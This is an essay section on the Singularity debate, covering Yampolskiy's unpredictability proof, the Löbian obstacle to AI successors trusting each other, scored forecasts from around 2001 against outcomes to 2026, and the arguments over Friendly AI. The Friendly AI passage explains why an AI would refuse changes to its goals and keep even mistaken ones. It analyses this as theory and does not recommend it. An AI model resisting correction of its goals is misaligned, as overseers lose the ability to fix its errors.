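The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned the argument about chess moves into a general proof. He defined unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently predict what specific actions" an intelligent system will take, even if they know its final goals. His proof is a short argument by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
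2. The person can then make the same decisions, and is therefore as smart as the superintelligence.
3. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

The proof assumes that anyone who can predict a decision can also make it, and that making the same decisions is enough to be equally smart. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states the same idea for games too complicated for perfect play. One of its readers objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through its program by hand. Sullivan had made the same point in 1998 with his example of a sharp pencil and a large piece of paper. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. A person who examined one a second without stopping would need more than six years to reproduce each second of its search, and over a thousand years for a three-minute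 move. The proof therefore works only if predictions have to arrive in time to be useful, so it rests partly on Vinge's argument from speed.

Yampolskiy's proof also rules out only complete prediction. A player who could predict 95 per cent of a champion's moves might still lose every game because of the other 5 per cent, so someone could predict most of what a superintelligence does without being its equal. Yampolskiy accepts this, writing that people may still do better than chance, and he quotes Bostrom and Nielsen at length on what people might predict. The proof therefore supports Vinge about specific actions, where his critics had disagreed with him least, but does not affect the argument about broad outcomes.

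Yampolskiy adds support from Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way, such as producing a particular output. But the theorem has nothing to do with intelligence, since it covers stupid programs as well as clever ones, and it doesn't stop anyone from proving things about a particular program. Yampolskiy also cites contrary evidence from Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some processes are predictable on a larger scale even though nobody can work out their details without running every step.

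How much people can predict also depends on how well they understand the field. Yampolskiy quotes Arbital's arguments on both sides. People in the tenth century could not have foreseen everything that people in the twentieth could do, although their brains were the same, and it would be odd if we were the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. But chemists know the rules of their subject well enough to be confident that no mind, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold by ordinary chemical reactions.

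Yampolskiy's proof doesn't establish his conclusion that unpredictability will make perfectly safe AI impossible forever. An engineer who doesn't know which buttons people will press can still show that a lift's doors will never open between floors. Yampolskiy's conclusion depends on whether anyone could show something similar about a mind more intelligent than their own.

### Trusting a successor

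An AI that designs a more intelligent successor faces this problem too. Soares and Fallenstein point out that it can't check what the successor would do in every situation. If it could, it would already know all the successor's actions, and the successor wouldn't be any smarter. It has to judge the design in general terms instead.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, studied a simple model of such an AI. The agent has a safe default action, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that it does not fully trust. This component can suggest a different action, but it must supply a formal proof that the action's expected value is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof and follows the suggestion only if it is valid. As long as everything provable in the agent's system of logic is true, the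 agent never does worse in expectation than it would by taking the default action.

Now suppose someone proposes replacing the agent with a successor that works in the same way. The agent doesn't know what the successor will do, but it knows that the successor will depart from its default only when it has a proof. The agent could therefore approve the change if it could trust that any action the successor proves to be good is in fact good. Fallenstein and Soares show that this principle of trust is enough, provided the successor's default is at least as good as the agent's.

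An agent can't consistently assume that whatever its successor proves is true if the successor uses the same logic. Applied to the statement 0 = 1, this principle implies that the logic is free of contradictions. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent logic of this strength can prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem shows more generally that such a logic can prove "if *A* is provable, then *A* is true" only when it can already prove *A*. An agent that adopted the principle for every *A* could therefore prove anything, including that every possible action is at least as good as the safe default. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

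Fallenstein and Soares give an informal example of how an agent can trust its successors too much. An agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or prove that a later version will, so waiting is safe. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. An agent that uses ordinary set theory can't prove that its successor is trustworthy, so it presses the button itself.

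Fallenstein and Soares discuss two ways round the obstacle. An agent can start with a strong logic and give each successor a slightly weaker one, which it can consistently trust, but after a finite number of steps it reaches the weakest logic and can't justify another change. The more promising way uses an endless series of logics in which each can trust the next about a limited class of claims. These include claims that something is true at every moment, where a computer can check each moment separately. Their example is the claim that the AI has not destroyed the world by a given time. An agent using this series could approve any number of successors.

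The result shows that, in principle, a reasoner can be certain of something about all its successors without foreseeing any of their actions. But the agent in the model has an exact definition of the value of every action and reasons about the physical world by formal logic, which Fallenstein and Soares call unrealistic. To use the result, people would have to write the successor's design themselves, or at least be able to read the successor's goals from its design. Later research has not removed all the restrictions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that the results so far cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for an acceptable outcome rather than the best one. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that the standard logics of knowledge and belief also run into the obstacle, and proposes two that avoid it.

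The Löbian obstacle gives Vinge little support, because it doesn't depend on one mind being greater than another and arises even when an agent considers an exact copy of itself. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, the mathematician Nik Weaver (2013) described a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems using the same logic as the machine. When the assistant reports that it has proved a statement, the machine can't conclude that the statement is true, even though it knows that the assistant reasons correctly within that logic. It has to check the proof line by line, although it already knows that the check will succeed.

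### Understanding a result afterwards

People may be able to follow what a stronger mind has done even if they couldn't have predicted it, as Hanson expected. In the comments on *Expected Creative Surprises*, one reader asked whether games between two chess programs made sense to people. Another replied that they did, and that most new young grandmasters relied heavily on chess programs in their training. The second reader didn't know whether anyone had learned strategy from the programs. This is only one enthusiast's impression, but it suggests that people can follow games they could not have played themselves.

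Mathematics would allow a stricter test. Suppose a machine found a proof that no mathematician had found. Experts could check it line by line, as Weaver's machine does, and they might also simplify it or use the same method to prove something stronger. If they did either, they would be like Vinge's Mark Twain rather than his goldfish, because they would understand the proof.

But a proof is unusually easy to explain, because each step must follow from earlier ones by rules people already know. A superintelligence's plan for running an economy might be correct without containing any argument people could check this way.

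People could also lose track of mathematics even if experts could understand each proof. If a group of experts needs a month to absorb a proof and machines produce ten a month in its field, after a year the group will understand 12 results out of 120. It will know only that the other 108 are true, much as Weaver's machine knows what its assistant has proved. Hanson assumed enough people and enough time, but there may not be enough time.

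Understanding a result afterwards is also different from foreseeing it. In a game, someone who knows the stronger player's goal and record can predict the outcome that matters, which is who wins. As Yampolskiy points out, the developers of IBM's quiz program Watson and of AlphaZero, which plays Go, did not know what their systems would do at each turn, but they knew that the systems would try to win. Someone who knows that a machine is good at mathematics and is looking for proofs can likewise predict that it will find some. But if the machine is working on an unsettled conjecture, people can't predict from its goal and record whether the conjecture will prove true or false without doing the mathematics themselves.

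## Whether forecasts have failed as the predicted dates approached

More and Sandberg thought that as change speeds up, people can see fewer years ahead. By December 2026, enough of the dates that people gave around 2001 have passed to check this. Those forecasts are only indirect evidence about Vinge's own claim, which was about life after superintelligence. In notes for a talk in July 2010, Vinge (2010) asked whether people now knew more about the world after the Singularity, and answered "no". He thought they might know more about the run-up. Even perfect forecasts of AI up to the arrival of superintelligence would therefore not prove him wrong, and bad forecasts may have a more ordinary cause than a horizon.

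### The dates people gave

In October 2001 Spike Jones asked the Extropians list whether there was a word for people like him, who expected a sudden Singularity but not for about fifty years. Dan Clemmensen replied that list members mostly sorted themselves by the date they expected it. He expected it in 2006, and he put most "mainstream" projections between 2020 and 2050. Yudkowsky preferred to give probabilities. His peaked at 2008 to 2010 and fell below 5 per cent at 2005 and 2020, assuming no nuclear war or similar disaster.

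Eugene Leitl saw an advantage in predicting the Singularity for 2040 or 2050, because by then a forecaster who was wrong could escape into an old people's home or the "dewar", the flask in which cryonics companies keep frozen bodies. Yudkowsky answered that fear of embarrassment was a poor basis for planning. He put 90% of the probability between 2005 and 2020, and would extend the range to 2025 only if nobody organised a drive for the Singularity. He called 2050 absurd and added, "If I'm wrong, I'm wrong." In January 2002 he still gave 2005 to 2020 as his range and thought 2008 to 2015 more likely.

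Clemmensen admitted that month that his own date was arbitrary. In 1996 he had predicted a Singularity within ten years. He stood by it partly because, as far as he could tell, everyone else who had changed their date had moved it closer to his.

Hal Finney (2002) had seen dates move the same way on a prediction market, where people trade claims about future events. In 1996 he had set up a claim about when someone would win the Feynman Grand Prize, which requires building a robot arm that fits inside a cube 100 nanometres wide and an even smaller device that adds numbers. He suspected that this would take nearly Singularity-level technology. The market's date had moved from about 2030 to 2018. Finney was replying to a member called Harvey, probably Harvey Newstrom, who had offered to bet anyone $10,000 that the Singularity would not occur by the start of 2010.

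In the exchange that More and Kurzweil published in February 2002, More said he trusted general trends more than specific dates. He would say only that a posthuman Singularity would come no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100, with a best guess around the middle of the century. Kurzweil was more definite that June in an online chat published as *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (2002). He gave 2029 for AI that could pass the Turing test, by passing for a person in conversation, and the mid-2040s for the Singularity. Yudkowsky asked from the audience why superintelligent AI would need more than ten years to have its effect. Kurzweil replied that the first such machine would not transform history by itself, and that this would take many more machines, much improved and combined with nanotechnology.

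On SL4 in January 2003, Dani Eder based a forecast date on costs. He estimated that a computer doing a design engineer's work around the clock would be worth about $3 million. Using a wide range of estimates for the brain's computing power, he worked out when enough computing would cost that little, then added seven years for people to put it to use.

The AI pioneer John McCarthy refused to give a date. In *The Reality Club* (Sawyer and McCarthy, 2002), he agreed that human-level AI would come, but said it needed fundamental new ideas. He said it might take five years or 500, though he doubted it would take as long as 500.

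| Forecaster | Year given | Event | Date | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | 1993 | Singularity | 2005–2030 | Open |
| Clemmensen | 1996 | Singularity | By 2006 | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky | 2001 | Singularity | 2005–2020 | Wrong |
| Jones | 2001 | Sudden Singularity | About 2051 | Open |
| More | 2002 | Posthuman Singularity | 2020–2100, best guess mid-century | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2002 | Brain's computing power for $1,000 | About 2023 | Wrong |
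| Kurzweil | 2002 | AI that passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2002 | Singularity | Mid-2040s | Open |
| Eder | 2003 | Singularity | 2015–2030 | Open |

Harvey would have won his bet, and the Feynman Grand Prize was still unclaimed at the end of 2018. The predicted dates had been converging in 2002, but on the wrong answer.

The thirty years that Vinge allowed in his 1993 essay for creating superhuman intelligence ended in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that this model could complete programming tasks that took a person about four minutes. Vinge's wider window has not yet ended, and if Musk and Altman were right in 2026 that the Singularity has begun, it began within that window.

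Kurzweil's hardware date is the easiest to check. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in late 2022 for about $1,600, does roughly 8 × 10¹³ ordinary calculations a second, or 5 × 10¹³ for $1,000. Kurzweil's own curve reached that level around 2015. It is about 400 times less than his figure for the brain, or about fifty times less with the less precise arithmetic that AI programs mostly use. He had partly based his date of 2029 on the hardware, but AI has advanced far enough that the date still looks reasonable.

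All the dates that have failed so far were too early, but this is weak evidence that the forecasters as a group tended to predict too early. A forecast of 2006 could fail by 2026 because the date had passed, but a forecast of 2051 could fail by then only if the Singularity had already happened.

### Kurzweil's score

Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) offers much more to assess, because it describes 2009 and 2019 in detail. Volunteers scored the predictions for 2009 and judged about half of them correct. For 2019, the organiser divided Kurzweil's text into 105 statements and asked volunteers to rate how true each was that year on a five-point scale. Thirty-four people made about 3,000 ratings, and 24 of them rated every statement.

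Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that assessors rated 12 per cent of the predictions true, 12 per cent weakly true, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false, and could not decide about 10 per cent. They all agreed that five predictions about virtual reality were false, including one that phone calls would have three-dimensional images so convincing that people couldn't tell whether the other person was in the room. They gave the best marks to his prediction that there would still be a human underclass. They also rated highly a less obvious prediction, that people would protect their privacy with near-unbreakable encryption and still worry about databases that tracked their every move.

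Scores like these depend heavily on the scoring rules. One reviewer, who gave credit only when every part of a prediction was right, scored Kurzweil at 10 to 20 per cent on a set of predictions that a more lenient reviewer had scored above 50 per cent. Scores also depend on luck. Kurzweil had predicted that most meetings and most teaching would take place remotely, which was false in 2019 but came true in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

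Kurzweil's twenty-year predictions were much less accurate than his ten-year ones, as almost any forecaster's would be. He made both sets at the same time, so the difference doesn't show that the period over which people could forecast well was shrinking. Evidence for that would be ten-year forecasts from a later date, such as 2014, that turned out less accurate than his ten-year forecasts from 1999.

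His errors may also follow a pattern that a forecaster could correct for. Some readers of the results suggested that he was right about what would happen but ten years early, in which case the predictions for 2019 should mostly be true by 2029. Others thought he expected everything to happen twice as fast as it does, which would move that date to 2039.

### The signs Vinge told people to watch for

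Vinge also offered signs that didn't depend on dates. In his 1998 replies to Hanson's commentators, he imagined an analyst in 2050 who has to explain why the Singularity never came and why this had been obvious all along. He thought the most likely explanation was a law he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", by which the most that software can achieve grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each doubling would add the same fixed amount, so hardware a thousand times as powerful would add only about ten times that amount. Programmers who tried to build anything more ambitious would fail. Vinge called his formula a bungle because he had no measure of what software achieves.

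Vinge (2005) later listed the symptoms of this outcome. Large software projects would fail, demand for hardware would fall behind Moore's law, and software would not be good enough to help people design radically new hardware.

In 1998 he had advised people to watch how programmers built their largest systems. If they kept to deterministic engineering, in which every part does exactly what its designer specified, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to non-deterministic, biological methods, the Singularity was probably on its way, and in ten or fifteen years "animals" might be the best description of the most powerful systems. He expected people to accept such systems even where lives were at stake, just as they had long relied on dogs.

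Programmers did turn to such methods. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explains that developers train a modern AI to predict a very large body of text, then draw out and direct the abilities that emerge, rather than designing each ability individually. Pachocki has called the result "an alien mind".

However, the change came later than Vinge expected. In 2003, Michael LaTorra reported an early example on SL4, a program running on a thousand Pentium chips that had evolved electronic circuits, 15 of which duplicated patented inventions. But in 2010, twelve years after his forecast, Vinge's strongest evidence of AI progress was the spread of computer models and Bayesian statistics through the sciences, neither of which is much like an animal.

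He also told people to watch whether the most effective research organisations still had crippling shortages of scientists and engineers. Nobody has measured this directly, but AI now does part of their work. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase.

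Vinge's other sign was "true, persistent technological unemployment", meaning more than jobs moving between sectors. It has not clearly appeared. Hanania (2026), in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepts that people who expected AI to improve very fast were right, but asks where the job losses and economic growth are. Max More had warned Kurzweil that businesses took decades to reorganise around computers, so mass unemployment may only be delayed. But if progress stopped now, Vinge's analyst would certainly mention its absence.

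### Too slow, or all over the place

Forecasters can correct for errors in one direction more easily than for errors in both. Suppose they expect 10, 11 and 12 of something in three different years, and the outcomes are 20, 22 and 24. They can double their next forecast and do well. If the outcomes are instead 3, 22 and 60, no single correction would have helped. A horizon should produce scattered errors like these, and they should grow as the horizon gets closer.

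In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The table gives some of the forecasts, including Todd's own.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
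|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
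| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | OpenAI published a solution in September 2026 |

All six forecasts underestimated the speed of progress, and Todd could explain his own mistakes. In early 2025 he didn't know whether a recent speed-up would last, so he guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also assumed that benchmark scores rise by equal steps, when a rise from 2 to 4 per cent represents as much progress as one from 10 to 20. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes and his forecasts had improved, which would have been impossible if a horizon had hidden the future from him.

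The mathematics forecast is harder to explain away. More than a thousand researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered that survey in December 2024, and 21 months later OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had put the chance of this by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". So the experts failed to foresee a development in their own field less than two years ahead. Still, people had imagined and named the outcome in advance, and a few expected it soon.

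Other forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Todd found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected in six months took six to eighteen. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from 2025, has superintelligence arriving during 2027. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), a check by two of the scenario's creators, found progress at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to 75 per cent. On most measures, progress was faster than the cautious forecasts and slower than the bold ones.

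Ramez Naam, who proposed "event fog" in 1997, thinks that forecasts based on tests exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could reliably complete at OpenAI grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or METR's test results implied, and the gap was widening. Todd and Naam can both be right, because most real work lacks the tidy problems and clear answers found in tests. Forecasters may need to raise their predictions for test scores and lower them for practical work.

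The tests have also become less precise. According to Lee, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, could complete programming tasks that take a person 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. The best figure had risen from 3 hours to 12 in the previous six months, and at that pace the range covers about eleven months of progress. The range was so wide because the model could solve some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could no longer measure the limit of its ability. This spread is in measurements of current ability rather than in forecasts, and METR can reduce it by adding harder tasks.

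None of these comparisons settles whether scatter has grown, since nobody scored forecasts from the 1990s or 2000s on the same measures.

### Better forecasters and closer dates

How far ahead people can forecast reliably also depends on who is forecasting. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) describes research by Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, who found in 2015 that superforecasters could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters could judge events 60 days away. In September 2026, an AI for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. An analysis in July had suggested that AI systems performed as well as superforecasters on another set of questions.

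If machines become better at forecasting as they speed up change, people could use the machines' forecasts to keep seeing as far ahead as before. Lorrey had expected something like this in 1998, though he thought people's own intelligence would grow. But the contest's questions were about events over a single season, such as whether an American state would restrict data centres. Success at these doesn't show that people or machines can forecast what a superintelligence will do.

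If a horizon were approaching, experts might also disagree more about dates. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* reports that before 2016 the median dates for an even chance of human-level AI ranged from 2035 to 2050. A larger survey in 2016 gave 2056 or later when it asked about human-level AI, and 2106 or later when it asked about the automation of particular jobs, so the wording alone changed the answer by about fifty years. Individual forecasts also varied. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* includes forecasts by the AI developer Peter Voss, who in 2007 expected it in less than ten years and probably less than five, and the researcher Shane Legg, who in 2009 gave 2028.

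Recent forecasts give much closer dates. In February 2026, METR's *Notes* included a model in which AI would do 99 per cent of AI research by about 2032. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that the takeoff to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029 if progress continued at 65 per cent of their scenario's pace, though they expected some things to slow progress. In November, Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation put fully automated self-improvement less than a year away.

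The forecasts are fewer years apart than in 2001, when Clemmensen's and Jones's dates differed by 45 years. The newer dates differ by about five. The disagreement has shrunk much less relative to the time remaining, since Jones's date was ten times as far off as Clemmensen's, and 2032 is about six times as far off as Mowshowitz's. The comparison is rough because the newer dates refer to different events and come from people who take rapid progress seriously. It gives no sign that the disagreement is growing, but in 2002 Clemmensen wrongly took comfort from converging dates.

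### A curve that bent

In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss, which gives a clearer view of what people can and can't foresee. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text. If the model gives probability *p* to the piece that actually comes next, its loss on that piece is −log *p*. The published figure is the average loss over a fixed sample of OpenAI's own program code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 in 2022, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37 per cent for the right answer. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to 47 per cent.

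In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's results, leaving out one internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Anyone extending the first line would have expected a fall of 0.1 to take four and a half years, but at the later rate it takes less than eight months.

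Someone with the right information might have foreseen the bend. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that many people in the industry knew OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. The company's president then described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research arriving at once. Pachocki also attributes the bend mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only in small part to automation. The bend therefore looks more like the delayed result of earlier work than the start of Good's loop.

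The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but thinks it possible because the sample of code was small. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, looked for an earlier acceleration on four other measures. It found none on one of them, a test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools.

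Loss also doesn't measure much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but not what the model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practises tasks and developers reward success. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either but scored 137, less than o3.

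Even with a perfect forecast of the loss, no one would have known what the models would be able to do. At a loss of about 0.76, an OpenAI model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that such abilities would appear at those levels. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, went further and said that "Not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear where. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

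At the rate of 2022 to 2025, the step from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken nearly three years, during which people could have found out what each new model could do. At the 2026 rate, it takes less than five months. People can see at least as far along the curve as before, but they now get much sooner to the part they can't see, as More predicted.

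## Whether an unknowable future leaves anything to do, and the charge of religion

Many people on the lists wanted the Singularity to go well, and some hoped to bring it about themselves. In the 1998 debate Bostrom pointed out that Vinge's strong claim would make this effort pointless. If nobody can know anything about the world after the Singularity, nobody can know how present actions will affect it. Concern for that world would then give no reason to prefer a careful AI project to a reckless one.

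### What people need to know in order to act

To choose an action for its effects, people need some reason to think those effects will be better than the alternative's, but they don't need to know what the effects will look like. Suppose someone thinks a careful team has a 51 per cent chance of building a superintelligence that leaves everyone alive, and a careless team 50 per cent. In a world of 8.2 billion people, the extra percentage point means 82 million more survivors on average, and calculating this doesn't require any idea of how they would live. Someone who knew nothing at all would have no reason to think either team's chance was higher, and so couldn't choose between them on that basis.

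The argument counts against enthusiasm as much as caution. In his 1996 essay, Yudkowsky urged people to reach the Singularity as fast as possible, but he also argued that it is futile to discuss life afterwards. If he was right about that, people can't say that such a life is worth reaching, and they have no more reason to hurry towards the Singularity than to prevent it.

Bostrom concluded that people should stop treating unpredictability as part of the definition of the Singularity. Vinge's milder claim of 1998 avoids the problem, because people who understand less than before may still understand enough to choose between the teams.

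Broderick took both sides at different times. In 1998 he warned that people who found the subject too frightening or too silly to analyse would lose the chance to keep control of events. Broderick (2012) wrote that if technology was rushing people into a Singularity, there would be "no knowable Chernobyl or Fukushima Daiichi to deplore in advance". People can't take precautions against a particular disaster they can't foresee, so the later passage leaves them very little to act on.

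Sandberg complained that the strong claim also ended many discussions. Someone would announce that nothing about the world after the Singularity was predictable, just as believers close a discussion with "It is the Will of God". He thought this encouraged people to see the Singularity as destiny and feel helpless. Hanson added that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked anyone who tried to analyse what came next, and he asked Vinge to rebuke the fans. Vinge replied that he liked to speculate about superhumans himself, and that if the transition was slow, it was "a matter of life and death" that people do so.

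Vinge limited the value of thinking ahead to a slow transition, which is odd, because it might matter even more in a fast one. People would then have no time to notice and correct their mistakes, and would have to rely on the preparations they had already made. Vinge expected a fast transition but hoped for a slow one, which he thought much safer. He imagined two countries with secret military projects, each convinced that the first to build a superintelligence would win permanently. As they spied on each other, the race would shrink to a few final hours in which both took enormous risks, and Vinge thought this might cause a real extinction. Anyone who agrees can already work to keep such a race from starting.

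Vinge gave much the same advice in June 2002, in an online chat with Kurzweil. Yudkowsky asked what the two would say to the first team to build a self-improving AI if its members were in the chatroom. Kurzweil doubted that there was a clear threshold, and offered "Respect your elders". In the version of the chat that he and Kurzweil published, Vinge found it very hard to think of surefire safety advice, but bet that arms races against the clock were the most likely to end in "hellish disasters".

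### People with an idea and people with a cause

A programmer in the same chat asked how to take part in research leading to the Singularity. Kurzweil answered that it would emerge from many thousands of smaller advances and that there was no single field of Singularity study.

On 15 June, two days after Kurzweil's site published the chat, members of the SL4 list were arguing about him. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, thought Kurzweil was partly trying to nudge the Singularity in a better direction. Yudkowsky replied that whenever he had raised the idea of influencing the Singularity, Kurzweil had met it with "blank incomprehension". He thought this was because anyone who says an action will improve the chances of a good Singularity implies that without it the Singularity might go wrong or never happen. In his view, a speaker who succeeds by convincing an audience that the event is coming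 would hear that as a weakness in the argument.

Yudkowsky concluded that Kurzweil was a man with an idea, whereas the members of SL4 were "people with a cause". He said he would reconsider if Kurzweil called on students to enter relevant professions or paid for some research into modelling the brain. He also conceded that Kurzweil probably helped the cause by accident, because readers who liked his books might search for the word "Singularity" and find the Singularity Institute.

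Some of this was unfair. Yudkowsky wrote that Kurzweil would never admit that anyone might build AI without copying the brain. But in his exchange with More, published four months earlier, Kurzweil had said that copying the brain was not the only way, and that he used it to show that at least one route existed. He also said that technology might go wrong, with "profoundly disturbing consequences", and that people had to stay focused on ethics.

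The exchange mostly supports Yudkowsky, though, on whether anyone could change the course of events. Kurzweil called it "essentially impossible" to halt technological progress. Two world wars had not disrupted his trends, and the Great Depression appeared only as a slight deviation. He compared laws against particular technologies to stones in a river. In his view, the controversy over embryonic stem cell research had even sped up work on turning one type of cell directly into another. He told the chat audience that only "a total disaster", which he thought possible but unlikely, could stop the process.

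More answered that history since the Enlightenment had made him wary of all arguments for inevitability. He thought a posthuman future was very likely, but that it would take hard work, some wisdom and some luck. He added that delays too small to affect the long-term trend still matter to individuals, such as a patient who dies of a nerve disease because religious conservatives have held up a treatment. Kurzweil strongly agreed.

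The Singularity Institute's supporters also used the word "inevitable". *Singularitarian FAQ*, an introduction Gordon Worley edited for people who already knew something about transhumanism, said that Singularitarians thought the Singularity inevitable and so emphasized making it safe. According to the FAQ, most of them also agreed that if it had not come by 2030, a catastrophe had probably prevented it. "Inevitable" therefore meant "inevitable unless something goes terribly wrong", which is close to what Kurzweil said in the chat.

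The two sides differed more over whether anyone still had to make sure the Singularity went well. Kurzweil expected the new intelligence to count as human, because it would grow out of human civilisation. He also thought the thoughtful parts of that civilisation were more likely to build it, since the thoughtless parts wouldn't have the capacity. The Singularity Institute thought the outcome could depend on how one team designed one machine.

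### What Friendly AI takes for granted

Gardner Dozois, the science-fiction editor who hosted the 2002 chat, asked why vastly superior machines should bother to serve people. Kurzweil answered that they would want to preserve their heritage, at least for a while, just as people value things from their own past. Vinge quoted a reply Yudkowsky had given at a conference: "They were designed originally to like us."

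Kurzweil's answer relies on what superintelligences will happen to value and leaves people nothing to do. Yudkowsky's answer, which sums up the institute's programme, relies on the designers to build "Friendly AI", his name for an AI made from the start to want what is good for people.

Like Bostrom's track hypothesis, this programme assumes that the first machine's goals will shape everything that follows, so the machine must keep those goals while it rewrites the rest of itself. There is reason to expect that it would try to, because an AI has to judge any change to its goals by the goals it has now. If it wants people to be safe and foresees that the new version would not care about them, it has a reason to refuse the change. A forecaster can follow this reasoning even without understanding anything else the machine thinks.

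By the same reasoning, an AI would also keep a mistaken goal. Worley gave the example of a dim but powerful AI that is told to love its creator and turns the universe into copies of its creator. It has made no mistake by its own standards, so it has no reason to stop. The argument also shows only that a machine would try to keep its goals, not that it would succeed through thousands of rewrites. If goals drift at random, building the machine carefully makes no difference to the outcome, and Bostrom's argument for doing nothing applies again.

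Nobody can consistently believe in both Friendly AI and a completely unknowable future, but the FAQ contains both beliefs. Worley compares life after the Singularity to the inside of a black hole's singularity, which nobody can visit and no simulation can reproduce. But he also promises a future about as close to "Utopia" as possible, with general enlightenment, an end to pain and suffering, and life for as long as anyone wants it. If the comparison were right, he would have no grounds for that promise.

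Worley admitted that an AI built at the time would very probably turn out badly, but he expected the danger to decrease within a few years. He thought the same research brought the Singularity closer and made it safer, so he saw no reason for delay, which he believed would lead to millions of deaths. His argument holds only if researchers learn how to set a machine's goals before they learn how to make it improve itself. Otherwise, hurrying makes the danger worse. Worley asked frightened readers to help make the technology safe rather than block the work.

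### "The rapture of the nerds"

Participants in the debate compared the Singularity to religion before most outsiders had heard of it. In 1998 David Brin placed Vinge's idea in a long tradition of hopes for human transcendence. People had once sought it through prayer, good conduct or mental discipline. In the last century, he wrote, they had also come to hope that knowledge and skill would raise them to a higher state, which he called "techno-transcendentalism." His examples included Marxism, Freudian psychology, eugenics, the nuclear enthusiasm of the 1950s, space colonies, and the belief that encrypting every message would bring perfect freedom. He noticed that people with such hopes often had contempt for existing society.

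Brin then said that he, too, thought a singularity highly likely, because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". He argued that only a rapid growth in wisdom could save humanity, because weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast. This argument is a good reason to want a singularity but not evidence that one will happen.

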